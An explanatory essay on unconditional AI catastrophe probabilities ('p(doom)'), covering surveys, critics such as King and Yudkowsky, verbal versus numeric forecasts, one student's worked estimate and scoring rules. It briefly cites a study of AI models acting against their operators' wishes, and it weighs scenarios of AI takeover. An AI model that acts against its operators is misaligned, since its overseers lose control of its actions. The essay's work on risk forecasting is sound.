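# The case for unconditional AI catastrophe probabilities

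## What an unconditional AI catastrophe probability is, and what is held against it

An unconditional AI catastrophe probability, usually called p(doom), is a single number for the chance that artificial intelligence causes a disaster on the scale of human extinction. It does not assume any particular policy, treaty or pace of development. Since about 2023, AI researchers, company heads and forecasters have stated such numbers in surveys, interviews and social media posts, with answers ranging from 0% to 100%. Some of the sharpest critics of this practice think the catastrophe is likely. Defenders reply that anyone who works on a danger has a rough idea of how big it is and may as well state it.

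### The terms and the formula

A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone whose credence in AI-caused extinction before 2100 is 0.1 finds it about as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten balls. The number describes what the person believes given their information, since the century happens only once and no frequency can be measured. Two careful people can therefore hold different credences.

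A *conditional probability* is the chance of an event on the assumption that something else happens, such as the chance of extinction if the United States and China sign and enforce a treaty that halts the training of larger models. An *unconditional probability* does not assume that any such event happens. Instead, the speaker estimates the chance that the treaty comes about, which is its *path weight*, and adjusts the total up or down accordingly.

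A *scenario* is a detailed account of one possible future, usually without a probability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) retells one called the Production Web, in which companies automate one department after another. A steel maker's purchasing software chooses suppliers whose own software quotes prices within seconds, and soon firms trade with one another without humans making any of the decisions. Readers learn how this could happen but still have to judge how likely it is.

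The *law of total probability* connects the first three of these terms. Draw up a list of paths S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ such that exactly one of them will happen, and write C for the catastrophe. Then:

P(C) = P(S₁) × P(C | S₁) + P(S₂) × P(C | S₂) + … + P(Sₙ) × P(C | Sₙ)

Here P(S₁) is the weight of the first path and P(C | S₁) is the risk on that path. The formula multiplies each path's weight by its risk and adds the products. As an invented example, suppose a person gives the halting treaty a 10% chance and puts the risk at 1% with the treaty and 11% without it. The total is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.11 = 0.001 + 0.099 = 0.10, so this person's p(doom) is 10%.

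The total is a weighted average, so it always lies between the lowest and highest risks that go into it. A low total can therefore come from an expectation that governments will step in. If the same person gave the treaty a 90% chance and changed nothing else, the total would fall to 0.009 + 0.011, or 2%. A reader commenting on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* argued that some optimistic forecasts surely factor in a ban or tight regulation, so nobody can use a low forecast to argue that regulation is unnecessary.

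### Where the name came from

The earliest known user of the label "p(doom)" was a sceptic. Tim Tyler, a commenter on the discussion forum LessWrong, claims to have used it from about 2009. In a 2010 comment, he warned readers interested in "p(DOOM)" against consulting an organisation that makes its living by selling doom. He meant what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. In late 2021, the safety researcher Rohin Shah used the term in a series of dialogues that MIRI published. It is unclear whether he got it from Tyler, heard it in private conversation, or came up with it himself. The term became widely used in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

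Many people credit the term "p(doom)" to Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and probably the best-known pessimist about AI. In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong user writes that they had half assumed so too and were surprised to hear him complain about it. Another user told Yudkowsky that he was himself to blame for p(doom), because his essay "Death with Dignity" had described the odds of success as remote. Yudkowsky answered that the essay was about fighting to change the odds and never gave an absolute number.

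### How far the numbers spread

The largest set of answers comes from AI Impacts, a research group. Katja Grace led its surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she recounts in the group's *FAQ* on the method. The group collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Respondents estimate the probability, with no date set, that future progress in AI leads to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

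Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the AI Impacts survey, reports a median answer of 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and a mean of 18.3%. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers with papers at six leading venues. About one in ten replied, and 1,580 people remained after the group removed those it had invited by mistake. The organisers suspect that the sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at those venues.

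A median of 10% can obscure how much researchers disagree. Hanania reports that in the same survey a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less, a quarter answered 25% or more, and some answered 100%. The spread was similarly wide in the previous round. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 researchers who answered this question in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%.

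Kauk then put the same question to 241 language models. Their answers clustered tightly around a median of 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. About a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk doubts that the models judge independently and thinks they plausibly repeat an average of what people have written. Someone who asks a chatbot for the risk will therefore get an answer close to what other chatbots give, even though people disagree about the risk.

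Recent figures from sources other than AI Impacts refer to a variety of events. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts by the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet. In late 2025, two MIT groups ran a panel in which experts anonymously rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, revising their answers after seeing one another's reasoning. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* covers the results and also mentions an older tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, filmed interviews with current and former staff of the big laboratories. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports two of the interviewees' estimates and Palisade's admission that the sample is not representative. One of these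 estimates, from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, also appears in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, where he calls it "ridiculously high". In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science posted a figure on X, which Shendruk (2026) quotes and attacks in *Stop trusting the extinction math*.

| Who answered | Event | Time span | Answer | Account |
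|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 Nordic researchers and experts | Extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control | Before 2050 | From "low" to 60–80%; some declined to estimate | Omni |
| 272 experts on the MIT panel | Over a million deaths, over US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | By 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of risk | IDM |
| Forecasting Research Institute tournament | Human extinction from AI | This century | Near 3% | IDM |
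| Anthropic's head of alignment science | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Above 10% | Shendruk |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Human extinction | None reported | At least 10% | The Jerusalem Post |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Human extinction | None reported | About one half | SMARTmania |

Three of these rows contain "10%", but they make very different claims. One is about every human dying within a decade, another is about the same outcome at no stated time, and the third is about harms that include a loss of US$100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can exceed.

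Older lists have a worse form of the same defect. Grey and Segerie collect individual estimates from 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy) to 0% (the investor Marc Andreessen), but warn that many of these people gave no time span and that "doom" could mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or something broader. Some people avoid the problem by giving no number. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who is on that list at 46%, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

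Question wording accounts for some of the spread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. The clearest case concerns dates. Portfolio reports that researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date moved to 2098. The two questions sound nearly alike, and AI Impacts cannot fully explain the 56-year gap.

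Answers to the extinction question seem less sensitive to wording. AI Impacts asked it in three versions, and the mean across all three was 18.2%, close to the 18.3% for the general version, although the other two versions could have shifted answers in opposite directions and cancelled out. In the 2023 round, the mean was 14.4% for the version with a 100-year limit and 16.2% for the version with no limit. A commenter on *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, a LessWrong discussion, attributed part of the difference to the time limit but found it far-fetched that much of the risk lies more than a century away.

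Much larger differences appear when the audience changes along with the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard event on AI extinction, with a question adapted from the AI Impacts one. Before the event, the median attendee chose the 40–60% bracket. The attendees were self-selected and the answer format also differed, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the wording. The organisers had also added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded" to the question. A respondent who takes that word seriously leaves out futures in which somebody impedes AI development, and so reports a conditional probability.

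Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* relays another objection, that asking about extinction promotes the idea. Answers do differ when the question is open. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also mentions, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. That result is compatible with the survey's extinction estimates, since a person can put the probability of extinction at 10% and still worry more about something else.

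### King's objection: nobody knows which event

Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, asks people who want to reduce the risk to drop the term entirely. His main reason is that it has no fixed meaning. He lists four things a speaker might intend, and says there are about ten more:

- the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years;
- the chance that AI kills us within 80 to 200 years;
- the chance that we die soon after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work), on the assumption that it arrives;
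- the same chance for superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability.

In a footnote he adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI ever kills us, and that many people also count nuclear war and climate change.

The last two items on the list are conditional probabilities, but people quote them as if they were unconditional. Suppose two people both think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving this century and a 40% chance of killing everyone if it does. If one reports 40% and the other multiplies the two and reports 20%, they can appear to disagree even though their estimates are the same.

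King argues that each meaning has its own cruxes, the questions whose answers would change a person's mind. A number for the next ten years depends heavily on whether today's language models can lead to AGI. Other versions depend on whether AGI would quickly turn into superintelligence, or whether superintelligence is hard to align, that is, to give goals that humans would endorse. People who don't specify which number they mean end up arguing about the wrong crux. He adds that people can confuse what their own model of the problem implies with what they believe after allowing for the chance that the model is wrong.

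A reader of King's post gave a worse example, in which the numbers hide both agreement and disagreement. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%. She means that humanity will probably lose control of its future, and she isn't especially worried that AI will kill everyone. Bob says 5%, and he means extinction. He thinks loss of control is 95% likely but acceptable in exchange for the technology. They nearly agree on the facts and disagree about whether losing control is acceptable, but they never discuss that disagreement because Alice thinks Bob has called loss of control unlikely.

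Defenders reply that a speaker can define the event in one extra sentence ("I mean everyone dead, before 2050"), and that a real conversation nearly always has room for it. They add that "I'm worried about AI" is at least as vague, yet nobody argues that people should stop saying it. King's side answers that listeners know to ask about a phrase that sounds vague, but "My p(doom) is 40%" sounds exact, so they don't ask, and the ambiguity does harm because neither party notices it.

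The Anthropic post gives some support to both positions. Its author specified that he meant all humans being killed within the next decade, which from September 2026 means by about 2036. Shendruk quotes him correctly, but a few lines later restates the claim as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". So people do not always repeat a definition accurately, even when it is given with the estimate. The definition does let a reader catch the error, though if he had written only that he was seriously worried, there would have been no date to get wrong. On balance, the rejoinder looks right about casual talk, where the definition is missing or gets lost. It has much less force against a survey or written forecast that includes its definition.

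King also thinks giving a number is unpersuasive, because most people find both explicit probabilities and the idea that AI might kill everyone odd, and tend to reject both when they hear them together. He points out that campaigners on climate change and nuclear war mostly kept their probability estimates within academic settings. He suggests getting people used to probabilities on harmless subjects first, such as a 60% chance of going to tonight's party. One reader objected that if you just say "it's risky", people can reply that all technologies are risky and we are still here, and that he knew no way to answer them without talking about probabilities.

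### Yudkowsky's five objections and the other charges

Yudkowsky's complaint begins with history. He had spent two decades, he writes, telling people to stop swapping made-up dates for the arrival of AGI at parties, and once they finally listened they invented p(doom) to swap instead. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces his five objections, which run as follows:

1. The useful quantity is the chance of doom conditional on an action.
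2. People with the same number may have wildly different models of what is going on.
3. The numbers are rough log-odds, and a mind that forces its intuitions into that form may do itself violence. He avoids doing it himself.
4. Most people lack the elementary training in calibration and prediction markets that they would need to state the number meaningfully, and others demand it of them anyway.
5. In practice the number works as a kind of astrological sign, which does not help anyone think without pressure about the underlying factual questions.

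Log-odds, in the third item, are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. On that scale, going from 90% to 99% is the same size step as going from 50% to about 92%, since each multiplies the odds by eleven. A person who thinks in such steps may have a fair sense of which way the evidence points but only a hazy sense of the resulting probability.

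The formula supports the second objection. The person in the earlier example reached 10% by thinking the treaty unlikely and the risk without it moderate. Someone else might give the treaty an 80% chance, with a 1% risk under it and a 46% risk without it. Their p(doom) would also be 10% (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.46 = 0.008 + 0.092 = 0.10). But this second person thinks unrestrained AI development is about four times as dangerous as the first does, and the two would probably disagree about how much effort the treaty deserves.

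In the fifth objection, Yudkowsky grants that people should, as a last step, combine their answers to the factual questions into an estimate of how things will turn out, which is an unconditional probability. He objects to people who start from that estimate or stop there.

Other critics raise overlapping objections. Some call the number untestable, since no forecaster would survive to get credit for correctly predicting extinction. Others call it falsely precise. Shendruk complains that it sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Nanda, who elsewhere gave his "at least 10%", once declined to give an interviewer a figure, partly because he had little confidence in his answer and partly because he thinks demanding quick numbers makes them look more important than they are. A third group finds the number fatalistic, because it presents as a fact about the future something that people can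 still change. King, like Yudkowsky, thinks the number has become a sign of group membership. A high number gains a person acceptance in one camp, while the other camp uses "doomer" as an insult.

Defenders concede much of this. One commenter replying to Yudkowsky thinks that anyone working to prevent an AI takeover should have models that yield a rough probability for it. But this commenter's biggest problem with p(doom) is that it blurs takeover, extinction, extinction through takeover and the loss of all future value, which have very different probabilities. The user who posted Yudkowsky's thread thinks most people should give a range instead of a single number. That user also wants to separate how likely doom is if we build superintelligence soon with present techniques from how likely it is all things considered. Hardly anyone defends using the number as a social signal, or claims that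 it reveals the reasoning behind it.

They don't concede that people should stop giving a bottom line. Another reply to Yudkowsky says it would be "crazy" never to state one when talking about AI takeover. The case for the number rests on five uses it has once the speaker has said which event and which years it covers. Listeners can learn from it how strongly the speaker believes, whereas "a serious risk" might mean 2% or 60%. Other people can check it, at least in part, against what later happens. Two people who disagree can turn it into a bet. A donor can compare it with the figure for pandemics or nuclear war when dividing a budget. And when one person answers 1% and another 80%, both learn that they have a large disagreement and can start looking for its source.

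## Stating a belief in numbers or in words

The simplest use of a stated probability is to tell other people how likely the speaker thinks a catastrophe is. Words can do this too, and most people prefer them. The case for numbers starts from evidence that readers misunderstand the words, even when they work with such phrases professionally.

### How readers take a phrase

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials behind the report, later told a State Department planner that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the planner, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant by it, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

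In a 1964 essay, Kent proposed a scale that tied phrases to numbers. "Almost certain" stood for about 93%, "probable" for about 75%, "probably not" for about 30% and "almost certainly not" for about 7%, each with a margin on either side. He called colleagues who resisted such scales "poets" and those who liked them "mathematicians".

Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who wrote about the psychology of intelligence work, described a test of 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports. They read sentences that were identical except for the phrase expressing likelihood, and gave a percentage for each. For many of the phrases, their answers differed by tens of percentage points. The sample is too small to show how wide the gap usually is, but these officers shared a profession and a vocabulary. The audience of a company head who calls AI "a serious risk" does not, so its members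 may interpret the phrase even more differently.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues retell a more damaging case in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in a written report that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable odds and authorised the landing. He might have authorised it even if he had read "30%", but he would have known what his advisers thought.

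### The argument from language

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* gives the general argument for using numbers. He imagines a team of experts that studies whether people can land on Mars by 2050 and concludes that it is "very unlikely". Reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then is also very unlikely, but the three chances are plainly different. The team could invent a phrase for each degree of likelihood and teach everyone what the phrases mean, or it could say 5%. "Unlikely" covers both 5% and 25%, though a space agency might well act differently depending on which it was.

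Alexander notes that "likely" and "unlikely" give a speaker two levels of probability, adding "very" and "somewhat" gives four, and whole percentages give about a hundred.

He also answers people who say that numbers replace reasoning. In his view, "Yoshua Bengio's p(doom) is 20%" is the same kind of statement as "climatologists believe global warming is real". It reports what an informed person concluded, and anyone who wants the reasons can read what Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has written.

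Having more levels means only that percentages can carry more information. If people can't tell a 20% event from a 25% event, the extra levels add only noise. Mark Lowenthal, a former intelligence official whose textbook Friedman and colleagues quote, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". That question has an empirical answer, at least for some kinds of event.

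### What rounding does to accuracy

Friedman and colleagues analysed 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited volunteers for tournaments run by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts came from 1,832 people and covered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. Everyone answered in percentages.

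1. The researchers graded the original forecasts with the *Brier score*, which is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. Someone who gives 60% to the fall of Syria's president scores 0.4² = 0.16 if he falls and 0.6² = 0.36 if he stays. Lower is better.
2. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of a verbal category. With three categories ("low", "moderate" and "high" confidence), every forecast from 67% to 100% became 83.3%.
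3. They graded the rounded forecasts and worked out, question by question, how much worse the score had become.

The table gives the rise in the Brier score, as a mean over the questions with the median in brackets.

| Wording that the rounding imitates | Levels | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases in the 2015 US intelligence guidelines | 7, unequal | 0.7% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
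| Seven equal bands, an earlier official scale | 7 | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Low, moderate and high confidence | 3 | 11.8% (7.3%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| "We assess that…", which implies only "likely" | 2 | 31.4% (22.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

The superforecasters here are the top 2% of performers in each year. Their losses from rounding look very large partly because their original scores were so good. If a superforecaster gives a 3% chance to an event that doesn't happen, the score is 0.0009. Rounding into two levels changes the 3% to 25% and the score to 0.0625, which is about 70 times worse.

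For the full group, rounding to the 2015 phrases reduced accuracy by less than 1%, which an opponent of numbers could fairly cite. However, the test assumes that readers convert every phrase back to the right midpoint, which Kennedy and Kent's colleagues did not do. Readers lose accuracy when the writer rounds, and lose more when they misinterpret the phrase.

Many estimates of AI risk fall in the lowest of the seven equal bands, which runs from 0% to 14%. Both the 3% from the Forecasting Research Institute's older tournament and the 10% median from the latest AI Impacts survey would get the label "remote". That median has doubled since 2023, but its label would not have changed.

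The evidence on whether people can use numbers well in that band is mixed. Superforecasters could, since rounding made their scores there 86% worse on average. For the full group, rounding made scores 3.4% worse on average but slightly better at the median. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, rounding improved both the group's average and median scores. So when an ordinary forecaster says 2% instead of "remote", the extra detail may not make the forecast more accurate.

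Even the best forecasters could not use anything like a hundred levels of probability. Friedman and colleagues looked for the smallest number of levels to which forecasts could be rounded without a statistically detectable loss of accuracy. For the average superforecaster it was about 11, which makes each step roughly nine points wide. This method tends to understate precision, because small losses are hard to detect in one person's forecasts. Still, the result gives little support to Alexander's claim that a superforecaster's 23% is measurably better than 20%.

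These results also bear on Yudkowsky's complaint that most people lack the training to state such a number meaningfully. Once the researchers controlled for overall accuracy, education and numeracy test scores predicted almost nothing about how many levels a person could use. Practice did, and so did a one-hour course in probabilistic reasoning that the project had assigned at random. People might therefore be able to get the training they lack in an afternoon, at least for questions about elections and missile tests.

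### What numbers do to the people who use them

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments in which national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. The experiments tested the common fear that exact numbers make decision makers reckless, and the results contradicted it.

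When the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among those who were poor at estimating. The researchers think training may correct this. If the result carries over to forecasts about AI, a number helps the person who hears it but can push a weak forecaster towards an extreme answer, such as 95% when their evidence supports 60%.

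Neither study shows that anyone can put a useful number on human extinction by 2100. The tournament forecasts were made an average of 76 days before their questions closed. Friedman and colleagues found similar results for shorter and longer forecasts within their data, but the longer ones still looked only months ahead, and they acknowledge that the data can't show whether the results hold for questions that run for several years. A person who can tell a 3% event from an 8% event in next month's news may be unable to do so for something that has never happened and has decades in which to happen. The defender can claim that careful intuitive estimates hold more information than vague words in world politics, a field many experts had considered too complex for numbers, but extending that claim to AI catastrophe is an extrapolation.

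### Calling a risk negligible is already an estimate

The argument from commitment doesn't depend on such extrapolation. Someone who calls the risk from AI "negligible" is saying that it falls below the level at which it would deserve attention, without saying what that level is. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, complains that when other philosophers confidently dismiss AI risk, he usually can't tell whether they think the risk is close to zero or think people should ignore it even though it isn't.

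Suppose a minister says the risk of extinction from AI is negligible. If she means one in a million, her critics need to show her evidence about AI. If she means 2% but thinks that figure is too speculative to act on, evidence about AI won't help, and they need to argue about how a government should respond to a one-in-fifty chance that everyone dies. Unless she gives a number, her critics have to guess which she means, and she can switch meanings whenever the argument goes badly.

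When someone states a belief as a number, readers can also ask whether the reasons given for changing it justify the size of the change. *My AI vibes are shifting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists reasons for its author's change of view, and one reader asked why those considerations took P(doom) from 5% to 1%. The question was reasonable, because the reasons would have to cut the odds to about a fifth of what they were. If the author had only reported feeling somewhat less worried, the reader couldn't have judged whether the reasons were strong enough.

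A number given with no event and no date commits the speaker to very little, though.

### False precision, ranges and resilience

Alexander argues that a probability doesn't describe how much the speaker knows. He is replying to critics, who often say that a figure such as 17% claims knowledge that nobody has. He compares the chance of heads in three cases. The first is a fair coin, and the second is a coin that is probably biased, though you don't know which way. In the third, a stranger has taken some process that might be a die or a presidential election, divided its outcomes into two groups, and labelled one group "heads" without telling you which. The right answer is 50% every time, though you know a great deal about the fair coin and almost nothing about the stranger's process.

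Ordinary language works the same way. Alexander says that vaccines don't cause autism, based on dozens of excellent studies. He also says that drinking monkey blood doesn't cause autism, because nobody has ever suggested it does and it would be strange if true. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports either answer can ask him.

"The case for unconditional AI catastrophe probabilities" goes too far in answering the objection that AI is too poorly understood for any estimate. It argues that a person with no knowledge should say 50%, and that anyone who finds 50% absurd must know something. But the 50% depends on how you list the possibilities. An equally ignorant person who lists extinction, permanent loss of control, and survival would give each a third, so total ignorance doesn't justify any particular number. The rest of the reply holds up, since people who reject 50% do have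 reasons, such as the fact that most technologies haven't destroyed the world, and they can base an estimate on those reasons.

The coin example answers only part of Neel Nanda's case for declining to give an interviewer a figure. He lacked confidence in any number, but he could have given one and said he held it loosely. The example doesn't address his other objection, which was to the custom of demanding numbers on the spot. An interviewer who wants an answer in ten seconds gets one based on ten seconds of thought, and other people may then quote it as the view of a Google DeepMind researcher. Nanda's "at least 10%" from another occasion may be a decent compromise, since it excludes lower figures without setting an upper limit.

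Ranges are the most popular compromise. The user who posted *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* thinks nobody should state a figure more precise than their calibration supports. The same user prefers even a rough range to "probably not", because percentages are a shared unit.

A range is ambiguous too, though. "Between 5% and 25%" might mean that the speaker can't choose a number within it, or that they expect to end up somewhere inside it after more thought. For a single decision the difference hardly matters. As Friedman and colleagues point out, a probability that is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range has an expected value equal to the midpoint, so a donor who has to act on "5% to 25%" will in practice act on about 15%. By giving the range instead of 15%, the speaker also warns the donor that the estimate could easily change.

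Gregory Lewis argued in a 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that a person whose best guess is 37% shouldn't blur it to "roughly 40%" or "fairly unlikely" out of modesty, because blurring discards information without telling anyone how unsure the person is. He proposed giving the 37% and separately stating how *resilient* it is, meaning how far the person would expect it to move with more thought or information.

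Suppose two people both say 10%. One has studied the subject for years and expects to stay between 8% and 12%. The other has read two articles and thinks a month of study has a three-in-four chance of lowering the figure to 2% and a one-in-four chance of raising it to 34%. The average of those outcomes is 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.34 = 0.10, so 10% is the right figure for this person to give today. If the average were higher, they should raise their number now instead of waiting. Both may reasonably act on 10% if they have to act this week. But the second person has much more to gain from a month of reading, and a reader couldn't tell that if both said only "roughly 10%".

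Lewis's proposal answers most of the complaint about false precision, but less of Yudkowsky's worry about forcing intuitions into log-odds. One commenter under the post about Yudkowsky's thread asked for a proper defence of that objection, saying that numbers are obviously clearer and let people check several estimates against one another. Another replied that a probability is a summary of someone's thoughts, and that calculating with it makes little more sense than rearranging the grammar of an essay's last sentence.

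The overconfidence that Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view, although it is a narrower harm than the one he worries about. Someone who shares his worry can think in whatever form comes naturally and convert the result to a percentage at the end, which is close to what Yudkowsky recommends.

### From about 3% to 17.42%

In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) revises an estimate he first posted in June 2025, when he was a mathematics student at George Washington University. He works from eleven claims listed by Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, who argues that anyone who doesn't expect doom must accept at least one of them. Robins assigns nine probabilities, because he treats two of the claims as one and puts no number on the last, that fear of AI doom is bad reasoning.

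| Claim | 12 June 2025 | 23 June 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI won't arrive by 2040 | 15% | 15% | 5% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| People will notice and stop a misaligned AGI | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% | 25% | 25% |
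| Researchers can align a superintelligence | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Once they have, we'll enjoy peace | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| An unaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| **Total from the claims** | 30.63% | 37.5% | 42.22% |
| **Published estimate** | 2.76% | 3.38% | 17.42% |

Both figures for 2025 are genuine. The first version of the post ended at 2.76%. In Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, the transcript of a debate between the two men, Robins explains that he then read an Anthropic paper on AI models that act against their operators' wishes. It led him to cut his estimate of the chance that AI would turn out aligned without any special effort from 40% to 15%. That lowered the claim about conquest from 50% to 25% and raised the final estimate to 3.38%, which he put in the post's title. His later post quotes only the updated figure.

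The total for August 2026 comes from following the claims along the branches of a flowchart:

1. AGI arrives by 2040 and goes far beyond human intelligence: 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405.
2. It is also a physical threat, doesn't become good by becoming clever, tries to take over, and resists all attempts to align it: 0.9405 × 0.99 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.4749.
3. Nobody stops it and it doesn't spare us: 0.4749 × 0.70 × 0.99 = 0.3291.
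4. In the remaining cases from step 1, which come to 0.9405 − 0.4749 = 0.4656, AI is harmless or aligned, but there is a 20% chance that things end badly anyway: 0.4656 × 0.20 = 0.0931.
5. Adding steps 3 and 4 gives 0.4222, or 42.22%.

The breakdown shows that more than a fifth of the total, 9.3 points out of 42.2, comes from futures in which no hostile AI takes over. A reader who thinks that aligned AI would almost certainly bring peace can set that part near zero and get about 33%. A reader who doubts that people will stop a rogue AI can put the chance back to 20%, which raises the total to 46.9%.

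Multiplying probabilities like this is valid only if each one is conditional on the earlier steps. Shapira warns that his claims are not independent events and that he didn't design them for exact multiplication.

Robins has never published the total from the claims, 37.54%, as his actual view. In 2025 he multiplied it by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters expected humanity to survive, and by 0.6 because people inside AI companies and governments seemed calm. Together these multipliers equal 0.09, which reduced the total to 3.38%. He called them *Bayes factors*. A Bayes factor is how likely some evidence is if a claim is true, divided by how likely it is if the claim is false, and it multiplies the odds of the claim. Robins multiplied the probability instead; applying the same three factors to the odds would have given 5.1%.

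In 2026 he dropped the adjustments for failed predictions and for the calm of insiders, calling his trust in the insiders naive. He still used the superforecasters' forecast, a median probability of 0.88% that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, and gave it 60% of the weight in an average: 0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

Very little of the rise came from a year of news about AI. With the 2025 multipliers, the 2026 claims would have produced 3.8%. The other 13.6 points come from Robins's change of method, which he acknowledges accounts for most of the increase. Someone who saw only the two headline figures could easily have concluded that the evidence had become five times more alarming. Readers can check where the increase came from only because he published every step.

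In the debate with Shapira, he held the number loosely. He began at 3%. After Shapira read out warnings from former security officials, he weakened his three multipliers and reached 8%, and a few minutes later he said that his gut feeling was still about 5%. His 95% error bars ran from 0.1% to 80% or 90%. Lewis asks for this kind of statement, and it made clear that the estimate might move a long way. Shapira considers anything from 10% to 90% sane and sees little point in arguing over 20% against 60%, which suggests that the second decimal place matters little.

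He also said that going from 3% to 8% is equivalent to going from 50% to more than 90%. But the first change multiplies the odds by about 2.8, which would raise 50% to only 74%.

The ".42" in the latest figure means nothing, and even the "17" depends on a choice that Robins admits is largely arbitrary. He averaged the two probabilities directly and notes that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale instead. Averaging the log-odds, with the same 60% weight on the superforecasters, would have given a new estimate of 4.9%.

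## Checking the number against events

When a forecaster states a probability, other people can hold them to it later. Defenders count this among the number's main advantages over a phrase like "serious risk", and it is a real advantage for forecasts of elections and wars. But a forecast of extinction can't be graded in the ordinary way, and the remaining checks either provide little information or test something other than the number.

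### How to grade a forecast

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a probability once the outcome is known. The Brier score, which Friedman and colleagues measured, is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose Anna gives 80%, 30% and 10% to three events, and only the first one happens. Her gaps are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. Their squares are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, which average about 0.047. Ben answers 50% every time, so each of his gaps is 0.5 and his squared gaps average 0.25.

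Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance, and says so, expects a score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. They would expect 0.25 from saying 50% and 0.30 from saying 0%. Saying 30% gives the lowest, and so the best, expected score. Statisticians call a rule with this property *proper*.

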